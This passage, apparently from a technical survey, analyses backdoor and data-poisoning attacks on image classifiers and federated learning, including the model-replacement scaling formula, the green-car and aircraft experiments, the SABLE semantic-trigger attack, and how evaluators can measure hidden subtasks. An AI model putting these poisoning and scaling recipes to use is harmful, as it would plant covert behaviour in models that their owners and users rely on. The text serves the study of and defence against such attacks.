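A supplier who can test the finished model can try several weights and keep the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker, who changes only the code that computes the loss, never sees the data or the model and can't do this. They therefore compute the weights during training with an existing method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that the loss rises fastest, and the training procedure moves them the opposite way. If g₀ is the gradient of the main-task loss and g₁ that of the subtask loss, the algorithm chooses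 the weights that minimise

‖α₀ g₀ + α₁ g₁‖²,

the squared length of the combined gradient.

Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular and g₁ is three times as long as g₀. With equal weights, a small step would reduce the subtask loss nine times as fast as the main-task loss. The shortest combination, with α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1, reduces both losses at the same rate. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination has length zero, and no small step can improve one task without harming the other.

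Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared computed task weights with fixed ones on a network that reads two-digit numbers. One pixel pattern made it add the two digits, and another made it multiply them. The clean network's accuracy was 95.8%. With a fixed weight of one third for each of the three tasks, main-task accuracy fell to 94.5%, and the subtasks reached 93.1% and 94.0%. With computed weights, the accuracies were 96.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%. The paper's text reports a main-task gain of 3% or more, but these figures give about 1.5 percentage points. Computed weights also did better than every fixed share of poisoned images tested. The advantage is modest, and a supplier who can experiment with the weights needs computed ones less.

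None of their image experiments is semantic in the sense used here. Four of them made an ImageNet classifier label images "hen" when they contained a nine-pixel pattern (tested in two training set-ups), a single altered pixel, or a toy placed in the scene. The fifth was the two-digit reader. In the sixth, an altered pixel switched a network from counting faces to identifying four particular people. Their only semantic backdoor is in a text classifier, which labels film reviews as positive if they mention the director Ed Wood. The backdoored model had a main-task accuracy of 91.3% and an attack success rate of 98%, compared with 91.4% and 53% for the clean model. The evidence that one network can learn a main task together with a semantic image subtask comes from the car and digit experiments.

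### Why both accuracies can be high

The two tasks require different labels only for images with the trigger feature. The main-task test set consists almost entirely of images without the feature, while attack success is measured only on images with it, so one model can score high on both.

A network must also be able to represent both rules. Bagdasaryan and colleagues credit part of their attack's success to the vast capacity of modern networks, meaning the range of functions their parameters can express. The usual tests measure how well a model has learned its main task, not what else it has learned.

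Developers can't simply remove that extra capacity, because networks also need it for legitimate tasks. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) builds on Feldman's theory of long-tailed data, in which many kinds of input are each very rare, such as objects photographed from unusual angles. Feldman showed that a model must memorise such rare cases to reach the lowest possible error on new data. The capacity that lets a network learn to recognise a car at a strange angle from a few photographs also lets it learn to classify green cars as birds from a few mislabelled ones.

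### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn the idea of spare capacity into a number. They consider classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. Let H be the set of functions that the learner can produce, P the probability distribution of ordinary inputs, and h* the correct rule, which they assume belongs to H. The learner can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k, no two of which overlap, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k some function ĥ in H satisfies two conditions:

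- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i;
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x is drawn from P.

The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs that a model could label in any way without changing its accuracy on ordinary data.

For example, suppose that two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each input, that x₂ is 0 for all ordinary inputs, and that the correct label is the sign of x₁. The classifier sign(x₁ + w·x₂) labels every ordinary input correctly for any w, so an attacker can use w to control the label of inputs where x₂ is not 0. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that if the ordinary data occupy only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, the classifier's memorization capacity is at least d − s. This result assumes that the attacker may add any fixed vector to an input and that the correct rule separates the two classes by a clear margin.

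They prove two main results about the sets of inputs that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. A successful backdoor attack exists if the memorization capacity for those sets is at least 1, and no attack can meet their conditions for success if it is 0. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the definition and both results.

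The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the complexity of H, the desired success rate and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the number of clean examples. A fixed number of poisoned images is therefore enough even when they are a negligible share of the training data. This is consistent with the earlier finding that correctly labelled green cars make a backdoor harder to plant. Manoj and Blum's trigger inputs have probability zero in the ordinary data, so a clean set of any size contains no correctly labelled examples of them.

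Some learning problems have no spare capacity. For example, the capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary must pass through the origin when the ordinary data fill a convex region around the origin without gaps, because any different boundary would misclassify some of those data. In another example, the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the classifier may change its label at most d times as the input increases, while the correct rule needs only s changes. An isolated exception requires two changes, one into it and one out of it, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

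The results depend on assumptions that an image classifier only partly meets. The learner must find a function with the fewest possible errors on the training set, the functions it can choose from must include a perfectly correct one, and neither of the two classes can be very rare. The trigger must also modify the input without changing its correct label, but a semantic backdoor does not modify the input.

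Ordinary data must have zero probability of falling in X_i, because the model has to be able to give X_i either label and still agree with the correct rule on ordinary data with probability 1. Photographs of lighthouses come close to meeting this condition in a task about vehicles and animals, but green cars do not, because they occur in CIFAR-10. One could relax the second condition to require agreement only with probability 1 − r, where r is the share of green cars, but Manoj and Blum's theorems do not cover that version. Their account explains why unused capacity makes backdoors possible, but it doesn't let an evaluator calculate how many subtasks a particular network could hide.

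### When the two tasks stop fitting together

The two tasks conflict most clearly when the trigger feature is common, because many ordinary images then get a wrong label. When Wenger and colleagues used fences, doormats and other everyday objects as triggers, accuracy fell by seven percentage points, although the choice of classes may also have contributed. Stronger evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' network with a subtask for 2s on a black background. Its accuracy was 95.2%, about four points below the clean model's, and rose to 97.4% when they removed the subtask. Removal lowered the accuracy of all 13 other networks. This suggests that the subtask itself was lowering accuracy, perhaps because many 2s in the collection have dark backgrounds. No study discussed here measures the effect of making a feature gradually more common.

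Too many mislabelled examples can also harm the main task, because the model may learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. The only measured case of outright failure is the pixel-pattern model that labelled most inputs "bird". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe another risk for networks with batch normalisation, which adjusts internal signals using their average over each batch. A batch of images that all have the same label can distort those averages. But a heavily weighted subtask does not always ruin the model. In the two-digit experiment, main-task accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, although the two subtasks together had two thirds of the fixed weight. No measurement was found of how many mislabelled examples are too many for a semantic image backdoor.

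The third possibility is that the network is too small, though the evidence for this is indirect. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 experiments in which they reversed the labels of part of a natural subgroup in image and text datasets. Models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. They explain that a larger model relies more on local information, basing each prediction mainly on training examples from the same subgroup. In the extreme case, the learner gives each subgroup its most common label, so an attacker who reverses more than half of a subgroup's labels controls the prediction for all of that subgroup without affecting any other. A smaller model has to share more of its rule between subgroups, so changing the label of one subgroup alone is harder.

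Jagielski and colleagues also found less damage in their small network than in their large one, but the large network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues found no such trend. Their green-car backdoor succeeded every time in both ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, and their striped-wall backdoor did slightly worse in the larger network. The comparison used six or seven test photographs, so it is weak evidence either way.

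A network can also do poorly on a difficult subtask while staying accurate on its main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face-counting network had a main-task accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 87.3% before the attack, but identified the four people correctly only 62% of the time. They attribute this low accuracy to the difficulty of recognising faces, a network design unsuited to it, and very uneven training data. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show that the network lacked capacity. No experiment was found in which a semantic image subtask failed because the network was too small.

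Choosing a smaller network to leave no room for a subtask may, in any case, make the model fail on rare inputs that it is supposed to get right. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues on pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network. Pruning left overall accuracy intact but disproportionately harmed performance on unusual inputs, and the harm grew as more parameters were removed.

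## Getting the subtask into a jointly trained model

A supplier who trains the whole model controls how often it is trained on the mislabelled images. A malicious participant in federated learning can train it on them only in rounds when the server selects him, and averaging with the other participants' updates then dilutes his.

### What averaging does to one contribution

Let G be the joint model's parameters at the start of a round and G′ its parameters at the end. The server selects m of the n participants, and participant i trains the model on private data until it has the parameters Lᵢ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the averaging rule as

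G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the m selected participants.

The global learning rate η sets how far the joint model moves in one round. If η = n/m, the new joint model G′ is the average of the m local models, and a smaller η moves it less. The image experiments used η = 1 with n = 100 participants, m = 10 of them in each round, so each participant's change was weighted by 1/100. Other versions of the rule also weight each change by the participant's number of images.

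A single parameter, or weight, might have the value 0.50 in the joint model. The attacker trains on mislabelled images and finds that the subtask requires 0.53. If he submits 0.53, the server adds one hundredth of the difference, and the weight becomes 0.5003. In the next round the honest participants start from 0.5003 and adjust it to fit their own data, which give them no reason to preserve the shift. The attacker may have to wait many rounds before the server selects him again.

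Simply training on mislabelled images fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried it with one attacker in one round, the subtask didn't appear in the joint model at all. An attacker can make some slow progress if the server selects them often, but the method gets weaker as the number of participants per round grows.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' solution is to exaggerate the submission so that averaging shrinks it to the intended size. Let X be the model the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let participant m be the attacker. Setting G′ = X in the averaging rule and solving for his submission gives

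Lₘ = (n/η)X − (n/η − 1)G − Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the honest participants.

The attacker doesn't know the last sum. But once the joint model is close to convergence, meaning that further training changes it little, the honest changes reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel. Dropping the sum leaves

Lₘ ≈ G + γ(X − G), with the scaling factor γ = n/η.

In the example, γ is 100, so the attacker submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.03 = 3.50. The server computes 0.50 + (3.50 − 0.50)/100 = 0.53, which is the value he wanted. If the other nine changes add up to 0.20 instead of cancelling, the result is 0.532, which is still close. The attacker does this for every weight at once, so the joint model is approximately X after one round.

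Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs a model near convergence and a good estimate of quantities such as the number of participants. The estimate may not need to be very accurate, since scaling factors below the exact value also gave high success rates in a word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Convergence matters more because early in training, the honest participants are all learning the same common patterns, so their changes add up instead of cancelling and overwrite the subtask. Backdoors that the researchers inserted in the first rounds of word prediction soon disappeared, while those inserted near convergence tended to last.

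### The car experiment of 2018

For their main image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants and trained a ResNet18 with 2.7 million parameters. With "bird" as the target label, they separately tested three features of car images as triggers: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). For each feature, they kept three images for testing and gave the attacker the rest, so no honest participant had car images with that feature.

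Like every other participant, the attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, but 20 of the 64 images in each of his batches were mislabelled cars. He made six passes over his data where honest participants made two, and he used a lower learning rate. This produced a model that had learned the subtask but was still close to the current joint model. He then multiplied his change to the joint model by 100. The researchers tracked the joint model for five rounds before the attack and 95 rounds after it. They measured the attack success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three test images.

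After one round with one attacker, the success rate was close to 100%, and main-task accuracy hadn't changed. The success rate declined over the following rounds, but not steadily. It dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, although nobody was submitting mislabelled cars any more. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate. His model contains the subtask, but most models with similar weights do not, and the honest participants' larger updates move the joint model towards those. Since the attack has also moved the joint model in the direction of the subtask, later training often leads back to a model that contains it. An evaluator who tested the model during the dip would underestimate the success rate a few rounds later.

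In a second experiment, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the participants for 100 rounds. An attacker with 1% of the participants reached the same high average success rate as one who controlled 20% but only mislabelled data. In a group of 100, the server selects the first attacker's single participant about once every ten rounds, and it selects an average of two of the second attacker's participants every round.

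### Why the striped wall outlasted the green cars

The backdoor with the striped wall worked better and lasted longer than the one with green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the honest participants' data more closely, so honest training is more likely to overwrite what the model has learned about them. The experiment gave all the green cars to the attacker, but the honest participants had many cars in other colours, and what a network learns from a blue or dark grey car probably affects its response to a green one. Fewer images in the data resemble a car in front of vertical stripes. The researchers add that if honest participants have images with similar features, the attack still succeeds but the joint model forgets the subtask faster.

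They offer this as a hypothesis, and the three features also differ in other ways, including the number of training images. The word-prediction experiments are consistent with it, since subtasks that began with a common phrase faded sooner than those that began with an unusual one.

Möllering's master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, repeated the car experiment with the same three features but a smaller network of about 800,000 parameters. The results were much less favourable to the attacker. A scaling factor of 20 inserted the green-car subtask but cut main-task accuracy by about 30%, which anyone monitoring the training would notice. A factor of 10 hardly affected accuracy, but the subtask was weak and soon vanished. With the same factor of 10, the racing-stripe backdoor was clearly present for only one round and had disappeared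 after five.

The thesis doesn't establish why the two experiments differ. The averaging rule may be the reason. If the server in the repetition divided by the number of selected participants (10) instead of the total (100), a factor of 10 would already replace the joint model and a factor of 20 would overshoot. That could explain the loss of accuracy at 20, but not the weak backdoor at 10.

Möllering then had the attacker take part in every tenth round, which is how often the server would select any one of 100 participants on average. The subtask then kept a high success rate for relatively long periods, especially when participants held very different data. With such data, main-task accuracy also fluctuated more, so the attack was harder to notice. Attacking in a single round is thus less reliable than the 2018 results suggest, but regular participation worked in both studies.

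### Do simple defences stop it?

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested model replacement under conditions less favourable to the attacker. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who trained the network on digits with blue backgrounds.) The main change was to let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, as if some phone owners had photographs of green cars labelled "car".

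Sun, Kairouz and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person. Each writer was one participant, and the server selected 30 per round. The attacker tried to make the model classify sevens by certain target writers as ones. The basic experiment had 30 target writers, with about 300 images in total. The researchers compared an attacker who controlled 3.3% of the participants, enough for one in every round, with one who controlled 0.33%, enough for one in every ten rounds. The attack's success depended heavily on this share and deteriorated when it was below 1%. Success also fell as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 50. The researchers say this is because a larger set of handwriting styles is harder for the network to fit alongside the main task, and because honest participants have more examples with which to correct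 it.

They then capped the size of each contribution, which prevents the greatly enlarged contribution that model replacement needs. In most rounds, 90% of honest contributions had a size below 2, and a cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. Because averaging divides each contribution by about 30, an attacker under this cap can move the joint model by only 0.1 in one round. A cap of 5 was too high by itself, but adding a little random noise to the parameters weakened the attack further.

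Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested the same two measures on word prediction, with worse results. The attack remained effective when at least 5% of the participants in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also damaged performance on the main task. Both studies can be correct, because they used different tasks, subtasks and shares of attackers.

### Aircraft that no honest participant has seen

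Wang and colleagues replied with a paper subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. One of their experiments closely follows the design of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues. It uses the same digit collection, with 3,383 participants and 30 per round, and the attacker again wants the model to read sevens as ones. But the attacker's sevens come from ARDIS, a collection of digits handwritten by Swedish priests in nineteenth- and twentieth-century church records, and no honest participant has any of them. The dispute is therefore largely about which subtask the attacker chooses.

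Wang and colleagues' aircraft experiment uses CIFAR-10, a nine-layer network called VGG-9, and 200 participants, ten of whom take part in each round. They downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines aircraft, shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and kept 49 for testing. Adding copies of each photograph rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gave 784 training images and 196 test images, all labelled "truck". The joint model already had a main-task accuracy of 77.68% when the attack began.

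Wang and colleagues tested two setups. In one, a single attacker took part at fixed intervals, from every round to one round in a hundred. In the other, a fixed pool of attackers made up between 0.5% and 5% of the participants, or one to ten out of 200. The paper plots main-task accuracy and attack success over the training rounds and describes the trends without stating exact values. The success rate rose more slowly with fewer attackers, but even an attacker who took part very rarely gradually inserted the subtask if training continued long enough. Across all their image and text tasks, they conclude that an attacker share of 0.5–1% is enough.

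Many of these attackers trained in the prescribed way, without model replacement, on a mixture of ordinary images and aircraft labelled "truck". This method had failed in 2018, but it works here because hardly anything in the honest participants' data contradicts the false label. Each small shift in the model therefore survives until the attacker's next turn, and the shifts accumulate.

A further test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues moved some of the Southwest photographs to honest participants, correctly labelled. The attack weakened as the attacker's share of the photographs fell from all to half to a tenth. It was still fairly strong at half, so a few honest owners of the relevant pictures are not enough protection. The same pattern appeared in all five tasks, and it fits the results of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, in whose experiments honest participants always had correctly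 labelled examples.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for choosing inputs far from the ordinary data. Consider one layer of a network with weights W, and suppose the attacker changes them by Δ and leaves every other layer alone. Let x be the signal that an ordinary image sends into the layer and z the signal from an image with the trigger feature. To keep the ordinary output exactly as it was, he needs Δx = 0. To produce the target label, he needs Δz = We, where e is a change in the incoming signal that would have made the original network answer with that label. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Δ(z − x) = We, and therefore

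‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖We‖ / ‖z − x‖.

The closer the network's representation of an image with the trigger feature is to that of an ordinary image, the more the attacker has to change the weights. The inequality applies only to attacks that change one layer and leave the outputs on ordinary images unchanged, but it is consistent with the experiments, in which subtasks close to the ordinary data were hard to insert and honest participants' training easily removed them.

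The mixture of images mattered too. The attack was weak when too few of the attacker's images showed aircraft. The paper contradicts itself about using aircraft alone. Its main text describes that attack as weak, but its appendix describes it as slightly more effective than a mixture. The appendix's result is plausible in federated learning, where honest participants supply the ordinary aircraft images that stop the model from labelling every aeroplane "truck".

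Wang and colleagues also doubled and halved the width of their network. The aircraft subtask was easier to insert in the wide version and harder in the narrow one. This is more direct evidence about the effect of network capacity than the comparisons between ResNet18 and ResNet50, because the task and the subtask stayed the same. However, reducing capacity also lowered main-task accuracy, which is a drawback of using narrow networks as a defence.

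Wang and colleagues report that attackers with full control over their own training got past the tested size caps and robust averaging rules, but don't claim that this is true of every defence. Adding enough noise did suppress the aircraft subtask and also made the model worse at its main task.

Later work concentrated on making backdoors last. *Neurotoxin* (2022) describes its training method as always more durable than the baseline attack, but offers no guarantee where the baseline can't insert the subtask for even a single pass, for instance because the server adds a lot of noise. *Neurotoxin* also disputes a claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues that poisoning is ineffective in federated learning, arguing that the claim rests mainly on attacks meant to ruin the whole model, which are a different problem from backdoors.

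### SABLE: sunglasses and a small blue hat

Green cars are still the standard example of a semantic trigger, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses them to explain such triggers in federated learning. But most experiments in the field use synthetic patches. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) argue that defences tuned to these patches may seem more effective than they are. Their attack, SABLE (Semantics-Aware Backdoor for Learning), uses triggers that could plausibly occur in a photograph.

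They tested it on two tasks. In the first, the model classifies hair as black, blond, brown or grey in celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. The trigger is a pair of sunglasses and the target label is "black". In the second, the model recognises German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. The trigger is a small blue hat just above a stop sign, and the target label is one other sign, such as "yield".

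Each task has eight participants, two of them malicious, and all eight take part in every round. Every participant holds 1,000 portraits or 500 traffic signs. The attackers add the sunglasses or the hat with MGIE, an image editor that follows written instructions, and discard results with visible flaws. Each attacker trains on 300 edited portraits or 100 edited stop signs, labelled as the target class, and on the originals with their true labels. An extra loss term penalises the network when its internal representations of an original and its edited version are too similar. Since the two versions differ only in the sunglasses, this trains the network to respond to the sunglasses and not to the face. The loss also discourages contributions that would look unusual to the server.

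Herath and colleagues compared SABLE with a simpler attack that trains on the same kinds of images without the extra terms. They tested both attacks under ordinary averaging (FedAvg) and four alternatives. Trimmed Mean ignores extreme values of each parameter, MultiKrum keeps the contributions that lie closest together, and FLAME and FilterFL are designed to filter out backdoors. The first accuracy column below comes from training with only the six honest participants.

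| Task and network | Averaging rule | Accuracy without attackers | Accuracy with SABLE | Success of simpler attack | Success of SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet18 | FedAvg | 86.0% | 84.5% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| | Trimmed Mean | 85.5% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| | MultiKrum | 87.5% | 79.5% | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| | FLAME | 85.7% | 83.7% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| | FilterFL | 85.9% | 82.6% | 62.1% | 87.8% |
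| Hair colour, VGG-16 | FedAvg | 84.3% | 87.0% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| | Trimmed Mean | 83.0% | 80.5% | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| | MultiKrum | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.1% | 94.5% |
| | FLAME | 81.2% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| | FilterFL | 84.5% | 90.8% | 57.6% | 78.1% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | FedAvg | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| | Trimmed Mean | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| | MultiKrum | 96.3% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
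| | FLAME | 94.0% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| | FilterFL | 78.9% | 72.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

Under ordinary averaging and Trimmed Mean, SABLE has little or no advantage, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs. Its advantage is largest under MultiKrum, where its success rate on hair colour with ResNet18 was 84.5%, compared with 52.1% for the simpler attack. In that test, SABLE also lowered main-task accuracy by eight percentage points compared with honest training, enough to make a careful owner suspicious. FLAME was the most effective defence for hair colour with ResNet18, but it hardly affected either attack on traffic signs.

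In several rows, accuracy is higher with the attackers than without them. Herath and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary images that the attackers also contribute. Without the two attackers, the other six participants train on a quarter less data, so comparing the two accuracy columns doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor.

The attackers also make up a quarter of the participants and contribute in every round, whereas the 2018 attacker was one participant in 100. In a separate hair-colour test with ten participants, the success rate rose with the share of attackers, and it reached 100% under FedAvg, Trimmed Mean and MultiKrum when 40% of the participants were attackers. The figures come from the last ten rounds of training, while the attackers were still active, so they don't show how long the subtask would last after the attackers left.

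The comparison is also limited because the simpler attack follows Bagdasaryan and colleagues but sets the scaling factor to 1, which makes it ordinary training on mislabelled images rather than model replacement. The tables also omit how often a clean model outputs "black" for the edited portraits. With only four hair colours, that rate may be well above zero.

SABLE's triggers look natural, but the editor added them to the images, including those in the test set. SABLE therefore tests whether a network can learn a realistic-looking trigger, not whether the backdoor responds to unmodified photographs of people wearing sunglasses. The network might have learned traces left by the editor, much as an early version of the composite attack learned the seam between two half-images. Wenger and colleagues found that real sunglasses activated a backdoor trained on pasted ones, which gives some reason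 to expect the same here, but their face recognition system was trained centrally. Herath and colleagues leave physical objects to future work.

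## Measuring both tasks, and what an ordinary test misses

Several of the success rates above are hard to interpret because the researchers measured them on a handful of photographs or didn't report what a clean model does with the same images. To avoid these problems, an evaluator testing a model for a suspected subtask needs to measure its main-task accuracy, its attack success rate on unseen images, clean models' rate on the same images, and the model's errors on images that almost have the trigger feature.

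### What to measure

Main-task accuracy means little until the evaluator knows how much it varies between honest training runs. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training images, so two honest runs with different seeds produce models with slightly different accuracies. Berta and colleagues note that even a fixed recipe doesn't make training exactly repeatable, partly because parallel computation is unpredictable, so they varied the seed among the clean models they used for comparison. An evaluator who has the training data and the recipe can do the same and check whether the suspect model's accuracy lies outside the clean models' range.

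The attack success rate has to be measured on images outside the training set, as in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, because the model may have memorised its training images.

As a control, Berta and colleagues gave clean models the same trigger images as the poisoned models and counted how often each model output the target label. The clean models did so at about the rate expected by chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The poisoned models' success rate was close to their main-task accuracy. With ResNet18 networks, success averaged 90% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 94%, and both figures were 96% on a task with the faces of 100 people. With three other network designs, success was four to six percentage points below accuracy. A network apparently learns this kind of subtask about as well as it learns an ordinary class. On a collection of dog breeds, success (94%) was well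 above accuracy (78%), probably because it is easier to tell a dog from something else than to tell two breeds apart.

Testing near neighbours of the trigger images shows how closely the model has learned the attacker's rule. If the rule is to label green cars "bird", the near neighbours are blue cars, green trucks and green frogs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues scored only the trigger images. They call false positives "not well-defined" for this kind of backdoor because the model also correctly labels real birds "bird". An evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving out real birds, counting the other images without the trigger feature that the model labels "bird", and subtracting a clean model's count on the same images.

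For the green-car subtask, the tests and their likely results are as follows.

| Test images | What to count | Clean model | Model with the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Correct labels | Sets the normal range | Within that range or just below it |
| Green cars not used in training | Label "bird" | Almost none | Most |
| Blue, red and white cars | Label "bird" | Almost none | More, if the model learned a broader rule |
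| Green objects other than cars and birds | Label "bird" | Few | More, if the model learned a broader rule |
| Things outside the task, such as fruit | Label "bird" | Varies between models | Possibly many |

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger feature can run only the first and last of these tests.

### Why the ordinary test misses a rare subtask

Suppose that 30 of 50,000 training images show green cars and that a test set of 10,000 images has the same share, 0.06%. The subtask then affects six test images and lowers accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. (The earlier figure of 0.05 points counted the 30 cars as a share of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images.)

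No one would notice such a fall in accuracy. A model with 94% accuracy makes 600 errors on 10,000 images, so six more would increase its errors by only 1%. A different random draw of 10,000 test images would typically change the measured accuracy by √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or 0.24 percentage points, which is four times the effect of the subtask. Testing all the models on the same images removes part of this variation, but accuracy still varies between seeds.

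Training more clean models helps only up to a point, because the evaluator has only one suspect model. If accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between an honest model's accuracy and the average of k clean models has standard deviation s√(1 + 1/k), which never falls below s. If s were 0.2 points, a fall of 0.06 points would be less than a third of s, however many clean models she trained.

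When the trigger images lie outside the main task, the test set contains none of them, and accuracy need not fall. Berta and colleagues poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes in each model, using a different kind of image from outside the task for each class. The models still averaged 93% accuracy, with an average attack success rate of 86%.

The evaluator may not have a single green car to look at. If a share r of all images has the trigger feature, the chance that n random images include at least one is

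1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If green cars appear in a fraction r = 0.0006 of images, a test set needs about 5,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one. With 1,000 images the chance is only 45%, and a 95% chance of including at least five takes about 15,000. Even then, a single green car classified as "bird" looks like any other mistake.

Sorting the errors by true class and predicted label makes the ordinary test more informative without further testing. Six cars labelled "bird" are 0.6% of the 1,000 cars in CIFAR-10's test set, and they would stand out if clean models almost never confuse cars with birds. They would be much harder to notice if the target label were "truck", which clean models already give to some cars.

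### How much a small held-out set can show

Researchers have to hold out images with the trigger feature to measure attack success, but they have few such images when the feature is rare. In the car study, the 1,000 test images for each feature were altered copies of only three photographs. Jagielski and colleagues are largely right that the study doesn't show how well the backdoor works on new green cars, though they are wrong that it had no held-out green cars.

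The 1,000 copies are not 1,000 independent tests. If a model labels a certain green car "bird", it will probably do the same when the picture is slightly rotated. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much such repetition is worth. Suppose there are N test images in groups of m copies, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ. The effective number of independent tests is

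N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With N = 1,000 and m of about 333, the copies are equivalent to six independent tests if their correlation is 0.5, and three if it is 1. They show whether the subtask still works when the framing changes, but provide almost no information about other green cars.

Suppose the model labels all three original images "bird". If its true success rate on green cars is p, the chance of three successes is p³, which equals 5% when p is 0.37. Three successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 37%. Treating 1,000 successes on copies of these images as independent would instead give a lower bound of 99.7%.

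If all n independent tests succeed, they support a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the success rate. Sun and colleagues' 100% success rate for green cars probably rests on seven photographs, which gives a bound of 65%. An evaluator needs 29 successes without a failure to support a bound of 90%, and 59 to support one of 95%. Finding 59 green cars by random sampling would take about 98,000 images, so it is far better to look for green cars directly.

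Other studies have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues' 196 aircraft test images are 49 photographs, each shown in four orientations. If the four results for a photograph always agree, the margin of error is twice what 196 separate photographs would give. In Jagielski and colleagues' face experiment, the most affected group, defined by race and age, lost exactly 40 percentage points of accuracy at each of three poisoning rates. This suggests that the group was very small, since two errors on five test faces would produce the same figure.

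### Spillover to unfamiliar images

A high success rate doesn't show that the attacker controls when the error happens, because the model may also assign other unfamiliar images to the target class. Berta and colleagues found that their poisoned models often did this. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 20 broad categories. They took the trigger images for a poisoned CIFAR-10 model from one category, such as fruit and vegetables, and tested the model on unfamiliar images from the other categories.

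The precision of a subtask is the share of the images it affects that have the trigger feature. Suppose the 20 categories are equally common and the model gives the target label to 90% of the fruit and vegetables. If it also gives that label to 10% of the images in the other 19 categories, precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 19 × 0.1), or 32%. If it gives the label to half of those images, precision falls to 9%, but the attack success rate is still 90%.

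When a feature is rare, even a low error rate on other images can sharply reduce precision. In the test set with six green cars among 1,000 cars, a model that also labels 1% of the other cars "bird" makes about ten more errors, so most of the cars it mislabels are not green. The loss of accuracy rises from 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points. None of the studies discussed so far reports how often a green-car subtask affects cars of other colours. An evaluator could measure this by collecting blue cars. If the model labelled none of 60 "bird", the rate for blue cars would be below about 5% with 95% confidence.

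Spillover makes a subtask less useful to an attacker who wants precise control and easier for an evaluator to notice. A mixed collection of unfamiliar images may reveal the target class even if the evaluator doesn't guess that the attacker chose fruit. But she has to run the same test on several clean models, because Berta and colleagues found that the classes of a clean model also differ widely in how many unfamiliar images they attract. A suspect model that labels 40% of unfamiliar images "bird" may just have a broad bird class rather than a backdoor.

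### What theory rules out

Some mathematical results imply that no test for backdoors can be complete. How much they matter to an evaluator depends on their assumptions.

Wang and colleagues prove that detecting backdoors is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Wang and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a neural network:

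- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), which stands for the variable, and another computes max(0, 1 − 2x), which stands for its negation.
- For each condition, the network adds the three relevant signals and caps the sum at 1.
- The network adds the results for all m conditions, subtracts m − 1, and outputs 0 if the total is negative.

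For inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Inputs in between can't give a higher output than 0s and 1s can, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If the correct rule is "always output 0", the network breaks it for some input if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A method that could always tell whether a network breaks the correct rule for some input would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

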